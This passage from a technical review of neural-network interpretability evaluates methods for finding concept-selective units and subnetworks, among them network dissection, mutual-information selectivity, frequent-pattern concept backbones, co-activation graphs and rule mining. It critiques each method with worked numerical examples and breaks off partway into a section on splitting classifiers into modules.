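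The evidence comes from a single photograph and is mostly visual inspection of what the channels detect. The objective has no contrast set, so it can select channels used for every kind of dog. The gradient estimate adds up contributions, so leaving out one channel that contributes +2 and another that contributes −2 appears to have no effect.

### Scores that miss bad matches

A score can be perfect for the wrong concept if it measures only how often the concept is present when the unit is active, or only how often the unit is active when the concept is present. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Every picture that activates the unit shows an animal, so "animal" gets a perfect score on the first measure. The unit is active on every dog picture, so "dog" gets a perfect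 score on the second. Intersection over union (IoU) avoids both mistakes. It divides the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true, which gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

They turned this into two tests. In one, they delete half of a concept's labels at random, and in the other, they add false labels. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 metrics they tried passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (another combination of the two one-sided measures) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is almost the same as average precision.

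AUROC failed, and an example shows why it struggles with rare concepts. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show dogs, a unit that ranks every dog above every other picture has an AUROC and an average precision of 1. Deleting five of the dog labels leaves five dogs among the 995 pictures labeled as non-dogs. AUROC then falls only to about 0.997, while average precision falls to about 0.61. Average precision is therefore the better choice for a rare concept, although its chance level depends on how common the concept is, so values from different datasets are hard to compare.

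### Overlap with a labelled region

Network dissection scores a convolutional channel by where in the picture it is active. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a dataset in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. The method has four steps:

1. Record the channel's activations at every position in every picture.
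2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labelled picture, and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area M(x) with the concept's labelled area L(x).

The score is IoU = Σ|M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ|M(x) ∪ L(x)|, with both sums taken over the pictures. A channel counts as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, but changing it hardly affected how networks compared with one another.

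The fixed 0.5% threshold puts concepts that cover a large area at a disadvantage. If a channel is active on 0.5% of the area and the concept fills 12.5% of it, the IoU can't exceed 0.04 even if every active position lies inside the concept. A channel that responds to sky could fail for this reason alone.

In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written for the same units. In the first convolutional layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. A channel can exceed the score threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring label. A user who searched those labels for "dog" could miss a channel that exceeded the threshold for "dog" but scored slightly higher for "cat".

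*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the method for matching only about a quarter of the concepts to any unit and for not testing whether the matched units affect the output.

### Mutual information and selectivity

Mutual information measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. It is zero if the two are independent, and it can detect relationships that correlation misses. It ignores direction, so a unit that turns off exactly when a dog appears scores as high as one that turns on. Anyone looking for units that turn on when the concept is present has to check the direction separately.

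Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, applied this measure to TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The inputs were emergency-department records, and the concepts were diagnostic codes. Their "neurons" are the 192 numbers that represent the prediction target after each of 12 layers, so they are not MLP units. For neuron i and concept j, with N neurons and C concepts:

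- t(i, j) is the share of neurons whose mutual information with concept j is at least as high as neuron i's.
- surprisal(i, j) = −log t(i, j)
- selectivity(i, j) = surprisal(i, j) / Σ surprisal(i, c), with the sum running over all C concepts

If neurons had no preference among concepts, the probability of a selectivity of s or more would be (1 − s)^(C−1). Knauer and Rodner take the smaller of this probability and t(i, j), then multiply it by 2NC to correct for the number of tests. Since t(i, j) is at least 1/N, its corrected value is at least 2C, which is never significant, so only selectivity can make a result significant. For example, the neuron with the highest mutual information with transport accidents, out of 2,304, had a selectivity of only 0.30 and a p-value of 1.

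The best neuron–concept pair was significant on two of the four prediction tasks. The highest selectivity among these pairs was 0.73, for congenital malformations, so no neuron came close to responding to one concept exclusively.

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) presents an interactive tool based on a simpler version of this method. Saliency is mutual information rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and selectivity is a concept's share of the neuron's total saliency. To get p-values, the tool repeatedly shuffles whole sets of diagnoses among patients and counts how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the real data. Keeping each patient's diagnoses together preserves the links between related codes, whereas the earlier formula assumed that the scores were independent. Under 1% of the neurons in a newer, 24-layer TabPFN were significantly salient and selective.

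Selectivity in both papers depends on which concepts are on the list. A neuron with a saliency of 0.3 for dogs and 0.3 for cats has a dog selectivity of 1 if "cat" is not on the list, and 0.5 if it is. ConceptTracer reports higher selectivity for the 24 broad diagnostic categories than for the hundreds of narrower ones, and attributes the difference to the formula.

### Labelling units with an ontology

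Concept induction starts from a unit and uses logical reasoning to find a label for it. It takes positive examples, negative examples and an ontology (a formal hierarchy of concepts). *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) used an ontology of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia to study the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of scene.

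For each unit, the positive examples were pictures that brought it to at least 80% of its highest activation, and the negative examples were those that brought it to at most 20%. The program linked the objects in each picture to the ontology and searched for the description that best separated the two sets. Its accuracy measure is the share of all examples that the description puts on the correct side. (Dalal and colleagues call this "coverage", but it is not coverage in the sense defined earlier.)

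Every label scored at least 0.96, but the scores turned out to mean little. The label "paper towels, jar" scored 0.999, yet none of the new web images that matched it activated the unit. One likely reason is that the method left out the difficult pictures, those between 20% and 80%.

The web images were a better test. Dalal and colleagues confirmed a unit's label if at least 80% of the matching images activated the unit at all, and 20 units passed. This rule ignores how often the unit is active on other images. The "crosswalk" unit was active on 88.7% of crosswalk images and 28.9% of the others, but the "building" unit was active on 89.0% of building images and 72.3% of the others. On held-out images, the "building" unit was not significantly more active for buildings than for non-buildings.

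GPT-4, given lists of the objects in the images, sometimes found a better label than concept induction did. For one unit, concept induction gave the label "footboard, chain". The unit activated for 88.9% of the images that matched this label and 66.7% of those that didn't. GPT-4 gave "bedroom", for which the figures were 95.8% and 36.1%.

### Thresholds and contrast sets

Dalal and colleagues also measured the false alarm rate, the share of images without the concept that activate the unit, on two sets of images. They used several thresholds, each a percentage of the unit's highest recorded activation.

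| Threshold | Central reservation, web images | Central reservation, scene dataset | Crosswalk, web images | Crosswalk, scene dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 85.0% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 21.5% |
| Above 20% | 58.0% | 34.3% | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| Above 40% | 19.7% | 14.9% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| Above 60% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

Raising the threshold turns an apparently useless central-reservation detector into a fairly specific one. It must also make the unit miss more real central reservations, but the published false-alarm table gives the hit rate only for the zero threshold. A sensible comparison needs the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. AUROC and average precision don't require a threshold, but labeling a subnetwork's units "active" or "inactive" eventually does.

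The choice of contrast set can raise or lower a unit's score. At the 40% threshold, the crosswalk unit had over six times as many false alarms on the scene dataset as on the web images, perhaps because the scene dataset contains more streets and road markings. Leaving out hard cases raises a unit's score. In the two-unit network, leaving out the sheep raises the AUROC of h1, the grass unit, from 0.67 to 1.

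Even with a well-chosen contrast set, a different sample of pictures could give a unit a different label. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating the labelling on resampled data and reporting a set of plausible concepts for each unit. This works with any labelling algorithm but takes more computation.

### Mixed units and distributed concepts

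A network that represents more concepts than it has units can't give each concept its own unit. Some units then respond to several concepts, and some concepts are spread over several units.

One response is to describe the mixture of concepts that a channel responds to. Lee and colleagues discuss work by Mu and Andreas that labels a channel with a logical combination, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". These labels overlap better with the channel's activity than single words do, but they don't make the channel any more specific to water.

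Requiring several units to be active together can improve specificity. Four units in Dalal and colleagues' network had labels that included "skyscraper". The best known of them, unit 22, was active on 99.4% of skyscraper images and 54.9% of other images. All four were active together on 80.6% of skyscraper images and 13.1% of others, so the false alarm rate fell by about three quarters while the hit rate fell by about a fifth.

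A concept can also correspond to a weighted combination of units, which is a direction in the space of activations. Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested whether individual units match concepts better than other directions do. They randomly rotated a layer's 256 channels, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with individual channels. But reversing the rotation before the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so a network can work equally well without this alignment.

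Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, search directly for groups of directions in a layer's activations. They choose the groups that contribute most to the prediction, because activations may vary strongly along a direction that has no effect on it. For the class "basketball", the four groups found in one layer picked out the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. But each direction can involve every unit in the layer, so the method can find a distributed concept without producing a small subnetwork.

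### Selectivity in larger models

Larger models have more units, so they might have more room for one concept per unit. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that this happens for a minority of units. They studied "Rosetta neurons", pairs of units from two separately trained models in which each unit's activations match its partner's better than those of any other unit in the partner's model.

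In language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units would have about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so they would make up a smaller share of all units. Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the other units stayed unselective in language models and became less selective in vision models.

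Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for limited space. In their mathematical model, giving a concept a cleaner unit helps the network, with diminishing returns, and helps most when the concept is important. As the network grows, more concepts get their own unit, while a longer list of less important ones remains mixed together.

Their measures of selectivity are indirect. For language models, they checked whether a unit's outgoing weights point towards a few words, and for vision models they asked GPT-5.4 whether a unit's top 20 pictures shared one visual feature. A more direct test used a single Rosetta neuron to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. It achieved an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary neuron that also responded to JavaScript and 0.06 for random selection. The contrast set was demanding, but the test covered only one neuron, chosen for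 a concept it was known to fit.

### Steering concept-selective neurons

*Psychological Concept Neurons* tests whether units that detect a concept also affect what a language model writes. The concepts were the Big Five personality traits, and the inputs were 60 questionnaire statements, each belonging to one trait. The researchers ranked MLP units by their average precision in distinguishing one trait's statements from all the others.

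The top units for different traits overlapped much less than chance would predict. That is partly a result of the method, since a unit that ranks one trait's statements first has to rank the others lower. Also, with only 60 statements and a very large number of units, some units will separate the traits well by luck.

The researchers then set the top 30% of units for a trait to the 99th percentile of their activations on that trait's statements. They also set the units for the statement's true trait to a low value. They measured the effect inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the trait from a layer's activations. Steering at one layer changed the probe's prediction to the chosen trait in over 80% of cases for some traits, with few changes to other traits.

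The effect on the model's own answer was weaker. When the model was asked to name the trait a statement described, steering units throughout the network produced the chosen trait at most about half the time. Attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often produced "extraversion" instead. Steering a single layer, which had worked well on the probe, had almost no effect on the answer.

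The probe uses activations close to the ones that the researchers changed, while the model's answer also depends on later layers. A change in the probe's output is therefore weak evidence that a set of units controls the model's answer. Even the successful cases involved 30% of the MLP units, far too many for a concise subnetwork, and the task was to name a trait rather than display it.

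## Mining units that activate together

In Dalal and colleagues' network, requiring all four skyscraper units to be active produced far fewer false alarms than relying on one of them. Scoring units one at a time can't find such groups, and there are too many groups to try them all. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) points out that even a layer of 64 units has 2^64 possible groups, about 18 quintillion.

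Data mining has a standard method for avoiding this problem. To find out which products sell together, a supermarket can keep a list of transactions, each the set of items in one basket. The support of a set of items is the share of transactions that contain all of them. Adding an item to a set can never raise its support, so if a set's support is below a chosen minimum, a program can skip every larger set that contains it. To apply this method to a network, researchers treat each input as a transaction and the units it activates as the items.

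### Building a concept backbone

Livanos and Davidson use this approach to find backbones without solving their integer programme. Each input's transaction contains its r most influential units. As in the programme, a unit's influence is its absolute activation times the sum of its absolute weights.

They don't specify whether these are incoming weights, outgoing weights or both, and the choice can matter. In the two-unit "exclusive or" network with both inputs on, h1 and h2 have activations of 2 and 1. Both units have an influence of 2 if we use outgoing weights, but h1 has 4 and h2 has 2 if we use incoming weights. If r is 1, using incoming weights would exclude h2, the only unit that detects the concept.

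A unit's influence also does not depend on which units it feeds. A unit that feeds only the "cat" output can be among the most influential units for a picture of a dog if its activation and weights are large.

The next step, Find Max Minsup, looks for the most frequent pattern that could serve as a backbone:

1. Set the minimum support to 100%, so that a pattern must appear in every transaction.
2. Mine the patterns that meet the minimum, and check whether they form a connected subnetwork with a unit in every layer.
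3. If they don't, lower the minimum by one input and try again.

A binary search would need fewer attempts, but mining tends to get exponentially slower as the minimum falls. One attempt at a very low minimum could take longer than all the attempts at higher minimums combined.

Livanos and Davidson state that the search always succeeds because every transaction has at least one connected unit from each layer. Choosing the r most influential units in the whole network doesn't guarantee this, since all r could be in the same layer. It is guaranteed only if r is large enough or the units are ranked separately within each layer.

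In a dense network, one unit per layer makes a connected pattern, and adding more units can't raise the support. Find Max Minsup therefore only has to find the most frequent combination of one unit per layer. The birdsong detector has only 256 × 32 = 8,192 such combinations, so a program could try them all. The face classifier has five layers and about 115 million.

The most frequent pattern may leave out others that are nearly as common. The last step, F-score thresholding, therefore adds the next most frequent patterns one at a time and stops when the F-score falls. The F-score measures how well the backbone predicts which units appear in the concept's transactions:

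- A true positive is a unit that is in both the backbone and the transaction.
- A false positive is a unit that is in the backbone but not in the transaction.
- A false negative is a unit that is in the transaction but not in the backbone.

Precision is the share of the backbone's predictions that are true positives, and recall is the share of the transactions' units that the backbone includes. The F-score is their harmonic mean. Each pattern's weight is its support divided by the first pattern's support, so rarer patterns count less.

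### A worked example

Suppose a network has eight hidden units and the concept has five inputs. Four inputs activate units {2, 4, 5, 8}, and the fifth activates units {1, 3, 6, 7}. Assume each set is connected and reaches every layer.

Neither the intersection nor the union of the five transactions is a useful summary. The intersection is empty because no unit appears in all five, and the union is the whole network because every unit appears in at least one.

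Find Max Minsup finds nothing at a support of 1. At 0.8 it finds {2, 4, 5, 8}. F-score thresholding then tries adding the other four units:

| Backbone | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 4, 5, 8} | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All eight units | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The F-score falls, so the search stops and {2, 4, 5, 8} is the backbone.

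The search would continue only if adding a unit raised the unweighted F-score. This happens exactly when the share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit is more than half the current F-score. In the example, a unit would have to be active on more than 40% of the inputs, but the remaining units are active on only 20%.

This rule is permissive. If three inputs activated {2, 4, 5, 8} and two activated {1, 3, 6, 7}, the first pattern would have an F-score of 0.60. Adding the second would raise it to 0.67, so the backbone would be the whole network, the trivial answer the method is supposed to avoid. Only their weights, 1 and 0.67, would still distinguish the two patterns.

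### Distinctness is measured, not enforced

The F-score uses only transactions from the concept itself. For the dog concept, a false positive is a backbone unit missing from a dog picture's transaction, and cat pictures that activate the dog backbone are not counted. The F-score therefore measures how well the backbone summarizes the concept, and a high value is not evidence that the backbone is specific to that concept.

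Suppose the five inputs in the example are dog pictures, and five cat pictures all activate {2, 4, 5, 8}. The dog backbone is still {2, 4, 5, 8}, with an F-score of 0.80. The cat backbone is the same four units, with an F-score of 1. The procedure does not prevent two concepts from having identical backbones.

As Livanos and Davidson describe it, the heuristic builds each concept's backbone without using other concepts' transactions or backbones, unlike the integer programme. They measure overlap only after building the backbones.

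Livanos and Davidson also state a theorem that the result is Pareto optimal, which means that no other backbone could improve coverage, overlap or size without making one of the others worse. It is hard to see how this could hold for overlap. If two patterns have the same size and cover the same inputs, but only one shares units with the cat backbone, nothing in the procedure favors the one that doesn't. The guarantee is also weak, because a tiny backbone with poor coverage can be Pareto optimal. They accept that the theorem doesn't indicate which compromise the method will reach, and rely on experiments to show this.

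### Coverage, overlap and running time

The experiments used 16 networks. Ten were versions of Bulbul, which won the 2018 Bird Audio Detection challenge, each trained on a different split of the recordings. They took a spectrogram of a recording, usually ten seconds long, and predicted whether the recording contained bird sounds. Five networks identified which of 12 people appeared in a photograph. Their input was an embedding, a list of numbers that another network, FaceNet, computed from the face. The last network classified handwritten digits.

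| | Birdsong, heuristic | Birdsong, relaxed programme | Faces, heuristic | Faces, relaxed programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage with the first pattern | 80% | – | 31.1% | – |
| Final coverage | nearly 100% | 60% | 64.5% | 72% |
| Final overlap | 3% | 30% | 51% | 55% |
| Running time | 12 minutes | 24 hours | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

On birdsong, adding 14 patterns to the first one raised the heuristic's coverage, while overlap rose only from 2.8% to 3%. On faces, overlap was high with both methods.

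The coverage figures are less impressive than they look, because the experiments use the looser rule, under which an input only has to activate part of the backbone. In the birdsong network, one active backbone unit in each of the two fully connected layers is normally enough. In the face network, an input must activate a backbone unit in all five layers, which may partly explain the lower coverage. Under this rule, adding patterns can raise coverage but never lower it.

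Livanos and Davidson don't report how many inputs from other classes the backbones cover. A backbone that covers nearly 100% of bird recordings might also cover most recordings without birds. The 3% overlap makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an input can activate units from both backbones.

### Backbones as classifiers

A second experiment gives better evidence that the backbones differ between classes. Livanos and Davidson compared each input's activations with the backbone of every class and predicted the class whose backbone was most similar. The median accuracy on birdsong was 78.5%, compared with 85.2% for the networks themselves. On faces it was 45%, compared with 60% for the networks and about 8% for guessing among the 12 people.

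Livanos and Davidson take this as evidence that the backbones are faithful to the networks. More directly, it shows that the backbones keep much of the information that distinguishes the classes. The accuracy figures don't measure how often a backbone and its network make the same prediction, and Livanos and Davidson found that the backbones correctly classified some inputs that the networks got wrong. A comparison with a simpler summary, such as each class's average activations, would also help.

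### Correcting the network's mistakes

Because the backbones are sometimes right when the network is wrong, Livanos and Davidson used them to look for mistakes. They built one backbone from the correctly classified examples of each class and another from the misclassified ones. For a new input, the procedure has three steps:

1. Compare the input's activations with the backbones for correct predictions. If the most similar one agrees with the network's prediction, accept the prediction.
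2. Otherwise, compare the activations with the backbones for mistakes. Flag the prediction if the input looks like a typical mistake.
3. Replace a flagged prediction. With two classes, switch to the other class. With more than two, use backbones for specific confusions, such as dogs mistaken for cats, to choose the replacement.

On birdsong, this raised the median accuracy from 85.2% to 91.3%, and each of the ten networks improved by 5% to 7.3%. On faces, it would have lowered the average accuracy.

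The flagging rates explain most of the difference. The procedure flagged nearly two thirds of the mistakes on birdsong and only 5% of the correct predictions. On faces, it flagged 21.4% of the mistakes and 12.1% of the correct predictions, and the confusion backbones could correct 33% of the mistakes. If that 33% refers to the flagged mistakes, the approximate results for every 100 inputs are:

| | Birdsong | Faces |
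|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 85.2 | 60 |
| Mistakes flagged | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Flagged mistakes corrected | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Correct predictions flagged and lost | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Correct afterwards | 90.8 | 55.6 |

The birdsong estimate is close to the reported 91.3%. With only two classes, every flagged mistake becomes a correct answer, and flagged mistakes outnumbered correct predictions that were wrongly flagged by more than two to one.

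In the face networks, only slightly more than half the flags were right, so even a perfect replacement step would have raised the accuracy only to about 61%. The replacement step was also poor, because it had to choose among 11 other people. There are 132 ways to mistake one of 12 people for another, and the least represented people had only 53 pictures each, so many of the confusion backbones must have had few examples or none. Livanos and Davidson also blame the small dataset, but they can't separate its effect from the effects of the number of classes and the network's low accuracy.

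The birdsong result is the strongest practical evidence for backbones of errors. It shows that the network's hidden activations contain information about its mistakes that its output doesn't use. A second classifier trained on the same activations might also find that information, but the experiments don't test this.

### Visualizing the patterns

For the digit network, Livanos and Davidson searched for artificial images whose activations most closely match a backbone. They used particle swarm optimization, which moves a collection of candidate images towards the best ones found so far and doesn't need gradients. The resulting images show the digits, and different patterns in the backbone for "5" correspond to its head, middle and tail.

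The images are suggestive, but the search could use only the top 40% of pixels for each class, so the images would have resembled the right digit to some extent with any backbone.

Livanos and Davidson report no experiments that remove a backbone to see whether the network still recognizes the concept, or that keep only the backbone to see whether it is sufficient. Their results show that the units are active on a concept and carry information about it, but not that the network uses them to produce its answer.

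### Using the other classes

Other methods of mining activations analyze all the classes together, so they can contrast each class with the others. A unit that is active on every input has 100% support for every concept, so Find Max Minsup would put it in every backbone. A method that compares classes can detect that the unit carries no information.

Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, do this with correlations. They build a "co-activation graph", whose nodes are the network's hidden units and its output classes:

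1. Run the network on a sample of inputs and record one activation per unit and input, averaging over the grid for convolutional channels.
2. For every pair of nodes, calculate the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the two rank the inputs.
3. Connect the pairs with a correlation above 0.3.

For MobileNetV2, a convolutional network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the graph had 4,012 nodes and 184,144 connections, about 2% of all possible pairs. These connections are statistical, so two units in the same layer can be connected even though no weight links them. Horta and colleagues chose the 0.3 threshold by trial, and they list its influence on the results as a limitation.

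To find the units for a class, a user looks up the hidden units connected to its output. A unit that is equally active on every input has no correlation with any class, so it doesn't appear. But correlations between pairs can miss units that matter only in combination. In the two-unit network, over the four inputs, the output y has a correlation of exactly 0 with h1 and −0.58 with h2. The graph would connect h1 to h2 (correlation 0.82) but leave the output unconnected, although the output depends entirely on those two units.

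Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, search for groups of units directly. Their program, ExplaiNN, treats a unit as active when its activation is positive and looks for rules of the form X → Y, where X and Y are sets of units in different layers. A rule means that the units in Y are usually active when those in X are. X can also be a set of class labels, so "husky → units 3 and 7" would mean that units 3 and 7 are usually active when the input is a husky.

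There can be millions of frequent rules, so ExplaiNN looks for the set of rules that gives the shortest complete description of the data, following the minimum description length principle. Suppose there are 100 pictures, including 20 huskies, and two units are active on the same 18 huskies and nothing else. Without a rule, describing which pictures activate one unit means picking 18 out of 100, which takes log₂ C(100, 18) ≈ 65 bits, or about 129 bits for both units. With the rule "husky → both units", it only means picking 18 of the 20 huskies, which takes about 8 bits for both units together. The rule therefore shortens the total description if writing it down takes less than about 120 bits, ignoring some fixed overhead. A unit that is active on all 100 pictures already takes no bits to describe, so no rule about it can shorten the description.

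ExplaiNN searches greedily because there are too many sets of rules to check them all. It starts with rules that have one unit on the right-hand side, then merges rules with similar left-hand sides as long as this shortens the description. A rule can apply when only some of the units on its left are active, which makes it robust to noise. If one item is enough, the left-hand side means "or". A rule with several breeds on its left needs this option because each picture has only one class label. Mining networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took up to six hours, and the experiments yielded between a few hundred and 3,000 rules.

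Fischer and colleagues also chain rules together. They mine rules from the labels to the last hidden layer, then use the units they found as the left-hand sides of rules for the layer before. For "totem pole", the chain leads from units whose visualizations resemble carved animals to convolutional filters that respond to vertical structures and to the roof-like top. Like a backbone, the result has units in several layers, but they are linked by regularities in activity rather than by weights.

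Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, restrict the mining to the parts of a picture that affected the prediction:

1. Use Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the areas important to a prediction, to select patches of the picture.
2. Blank out the patches one by one, adding each to the list until the change in the class's score becomes small.
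3. For each patch, make a transaction from the most active filters in the last convolutional layer and the predicted class.
4. Find sets of filters that appear in at least half of a class's transactions.
5. Recalculate their support over all the classes, and rank the rules "filters → class" by support times confidence.

A filter set's confidence for a class is the number of transactions in that class that contain the set, divided by the number of all transactions that contain it. If a set appears in 50 husky transactions and 50 others, its confidence for "husky" is 0.5. Confidence therefore measures specificity, which the F-score in Livanos and Davidson's method does not. Using patches can also exclude units that respond to irrelevant background, such as the grass unit in the earlier three-unit example. But if the network uses the grass to recognize dogs, the heat map should include it.

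### Shared units

Comparing classes reveals groups of units that several classes share. Requiring each class's units to be completely distinct would exclude these groups. Fischer and colleagues found units associated only with Siberian huskies, only with malamutes, and with both. Visualizations of the shared units showed features common to the two breeds, while visualizations of the husky units showed a sharper head with more pointed ears and visualizations of the malamute units showed fluffier fur.

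Another rule linked five units to seven breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese. Visualizing the five units together produced the breeds' characteristic face, but visualizing them separately revealed little. ExplaiNN also found three separate rules for Great Danes, each matching dogs of a different appearance. One compact pattern might cover only some of the Great Danes, which is a good reason to let a backbone contain several patterns.

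Meynen and colleagues also found filters that responded to several similar dog breeds. Two filters in the network ResNet50, for example, responded to huskies, malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs. Other filters responded to pictures with no obvious connection. One pair responded mostly to fish, but also to two pictures of ambulances.

Shared units may help explain why networks confuse certain classes. Horta (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis*, measured how many units each pair of classes shared in the co-activation graph, as a fraction of all the units connected to either class. The larger this fraction was, the more often the network tended to confuse the two classes, with a correlation of 0.50 for handwritten digits and 0.66 for pictures of clothing. This suggests that someone studying why a network mistakes dogs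 for cats could start with the units the two classes share. The correlation doesn't show that those units cause the mistakes, because pictures that look alike would produce both similar activations and more confusion.

Horta and colleagues also used an algorithm called Louvain to divide the graph into communities, groups of nodes with strong connections to one another. For CIFAR-10, the classes fell into three groups:

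- deer, dog and horse
- frog, bird and cat
- airplane, ship, truck and automobile

Ten runs gave the same result. A setting that favors larger communities merged the two animal groups. The communities show that the network's activity reflects broad categories, but they are too coarse to serve as subnetworks for single classes, since dogs share a community with deer and horses.

### Tests that change the network

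Unlike Livanos and Davidson, all three of these groups changed their networks to see whether the units they found mattered.

Horta artificially activated only the hidden units most correlated with a class. These units came from the first fully connected layer, which doesn't feed directly into the output. Activating the top seven units produced the expected class for all ten types of clothing. For handwritten digits, the network predicted the expected class 80% of the time. This is evidence that a few units can drive the output towards a class, but it doesn't fully test sufficiency, because the network may never be in such a state when it processes a real picture.

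Horta and colleagues also removed units in order of PageRank, a score that is high for nodes with strong connections to other high-scoring nodes. In all three of their networks, accuracy fell sharply when they removed the highest-scoring units first and stayed stable for longer when they started with the lowest. Ranking units by the sum of their correlations was unreliable, because on the clothing data, removing the units with the lowest totals reduced accuracy more than removing those with the highest. These tests measured accuracy over all classes, so they identify units that are important in general rather than for one concept.

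Fischer and colleagues tested individual classes in VGG-S, an ImageNet classifier. They took the last-layer units that ExplaiNN had linked to a class and set the weights from those units to the class's output to zero. Accuracy on the class fell to zero in most cases, and it fell much further than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen weights. The network often chose a closely related class instead, such as "spotted salamander" for "fire salamander".

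This shows that the class's output depends on those units. But removing only the weights into one output leaves every other class's score unchanged, so the test can't show whether the units are specific to the class. Removing the largest weights would also have been a harder comparison than removing random ones, many of which probably contribute little.

Meynen and colleagues set whole filters to zero and measured accuracy on the class those filters belonged to, then averaged over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tried transactions with 5, 10 and 25 filters per patch, and compared the results with random filters and with an earlier method by Oramas and colleagues:

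| Filters set to zero | Average number | VGG16 accuracy | ResNet50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.6% | 76.1% |
| Random | 10.0 | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| Mined, 5 per patch | 6.8 | 55.2% | 71.1% |
| Mined, 10 per patch | 10.2 | 45.7% | 68.6% |
| Mined, 25 per patch | 8.8 | 53.9% | 71.3% |
| Earlier method | 5.4 | 50.5% | 69.7% |

Removing the mined filters lowers accuracy far more than removing random ones. Meynen and colleagues emphasize that their 10-filter version lowers accuracy the most, but it also removes almost twice as many filters as the earlier method. Their 5-filter version removes more filters than the earlier method, yet lowers accuracy less. Mining therefore found relevant filters, but it was no better than the earlier method at finding a small set of them.

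The effect is also much smaller in ResNet50. This may be because its last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels, compared with 512 in VGG16, so other channels may make up for the removed ones. Meynen and colleagues don't report accuracy on the remaining classes, which would show whether removing the husky filters also makes the network worse at recognizing malamutes.

### Later work

The most direct follow-up to concept backbones is the dissertation *Advances In Explainable Artificial Intelligence, Fair Machine Learning, And The Intersections Thereof* (Livanos, 2024), which combines the original work with a chapter on backbones and fairness. It also argues for "machine-to-machine explanation", in which another program uses an explanation to carry out a task. Correcting birdsong errors fits this description because the backbone is useful even if nobody interprets it.

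*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) addresses a weakness of frequent patterns by selecting units for specificity, which Livanos and Davidson do not do. For each class, it ranks the units by how well they separate that class from the others, keeps the top k and builds logic rules from them.

*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) describes a class by both the units that are on and those that are off. Each input has a code that lists active units as ones and inactive units as zeros. An algebraic object called a neural ideal summarizes the constraints that all the codes of a class satisfy. In the two-unit network, the code (h1, h2) is (0, 0) with both inputs off, (1, 0) with exactly one on, and (1, 1) with both on. A backbone for "exactly one input on" can contain only h1, which is also active when both inputs are on. The code separates these two cases because it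 also includes the state of h2, which is off when exactly one input is on.

The disadvantage is that a code is long, with an entry for every hidden unit. In a network with hundreds of units, nearly every input could have its own code. A concise explanation would still have to identify the few units whose state matters for the concept.

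## Splitting a trained classifier into one module per class

Software engineers have tried to extract subnetworks that work as standalone networks, which Livanos and Davidson's backbones did not have to do. A large program is easier to maintain if each function sits in its own module, which a programmer can reuse or replace without touching the rest. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, tried to split trained classifiers in the same way, into one module per class. Each module receives the same input as the original network and outputs whether that input belongs to its class, such as the digit 0.

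### The three steps

Software engineers call a piece of functionality a "concern", and here each class is one concern. For fully connected ReLU networks, the method has three steps:

1. Concern identification runs up to 1,000 training examples of the class through the network and removes the edges (weights) of inactive units. Edges into the output layer are exempt.
2. Tangling identification runs examples of the other classes and restores the edges into the units they activate.
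3. Concern modularization keeps the class's own output and merges the others into one "not this class" output, whose weights are the averages of theirs. The final version first merges the last-layer units that feed only the other classes.

The second step is necessary because the stripped network outputs "0" for every input. Pan and Rajan compare this network to a program whose if-statement has been removed, leaving one branch to run unconditionally.

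The rule for updating edges is stricter than it sounds. Take a hidden unit with incoming weights of 0.8 and −0.5, ignoring its bias, in the module for "0":

| Example | Unit | First weight | Second weight |
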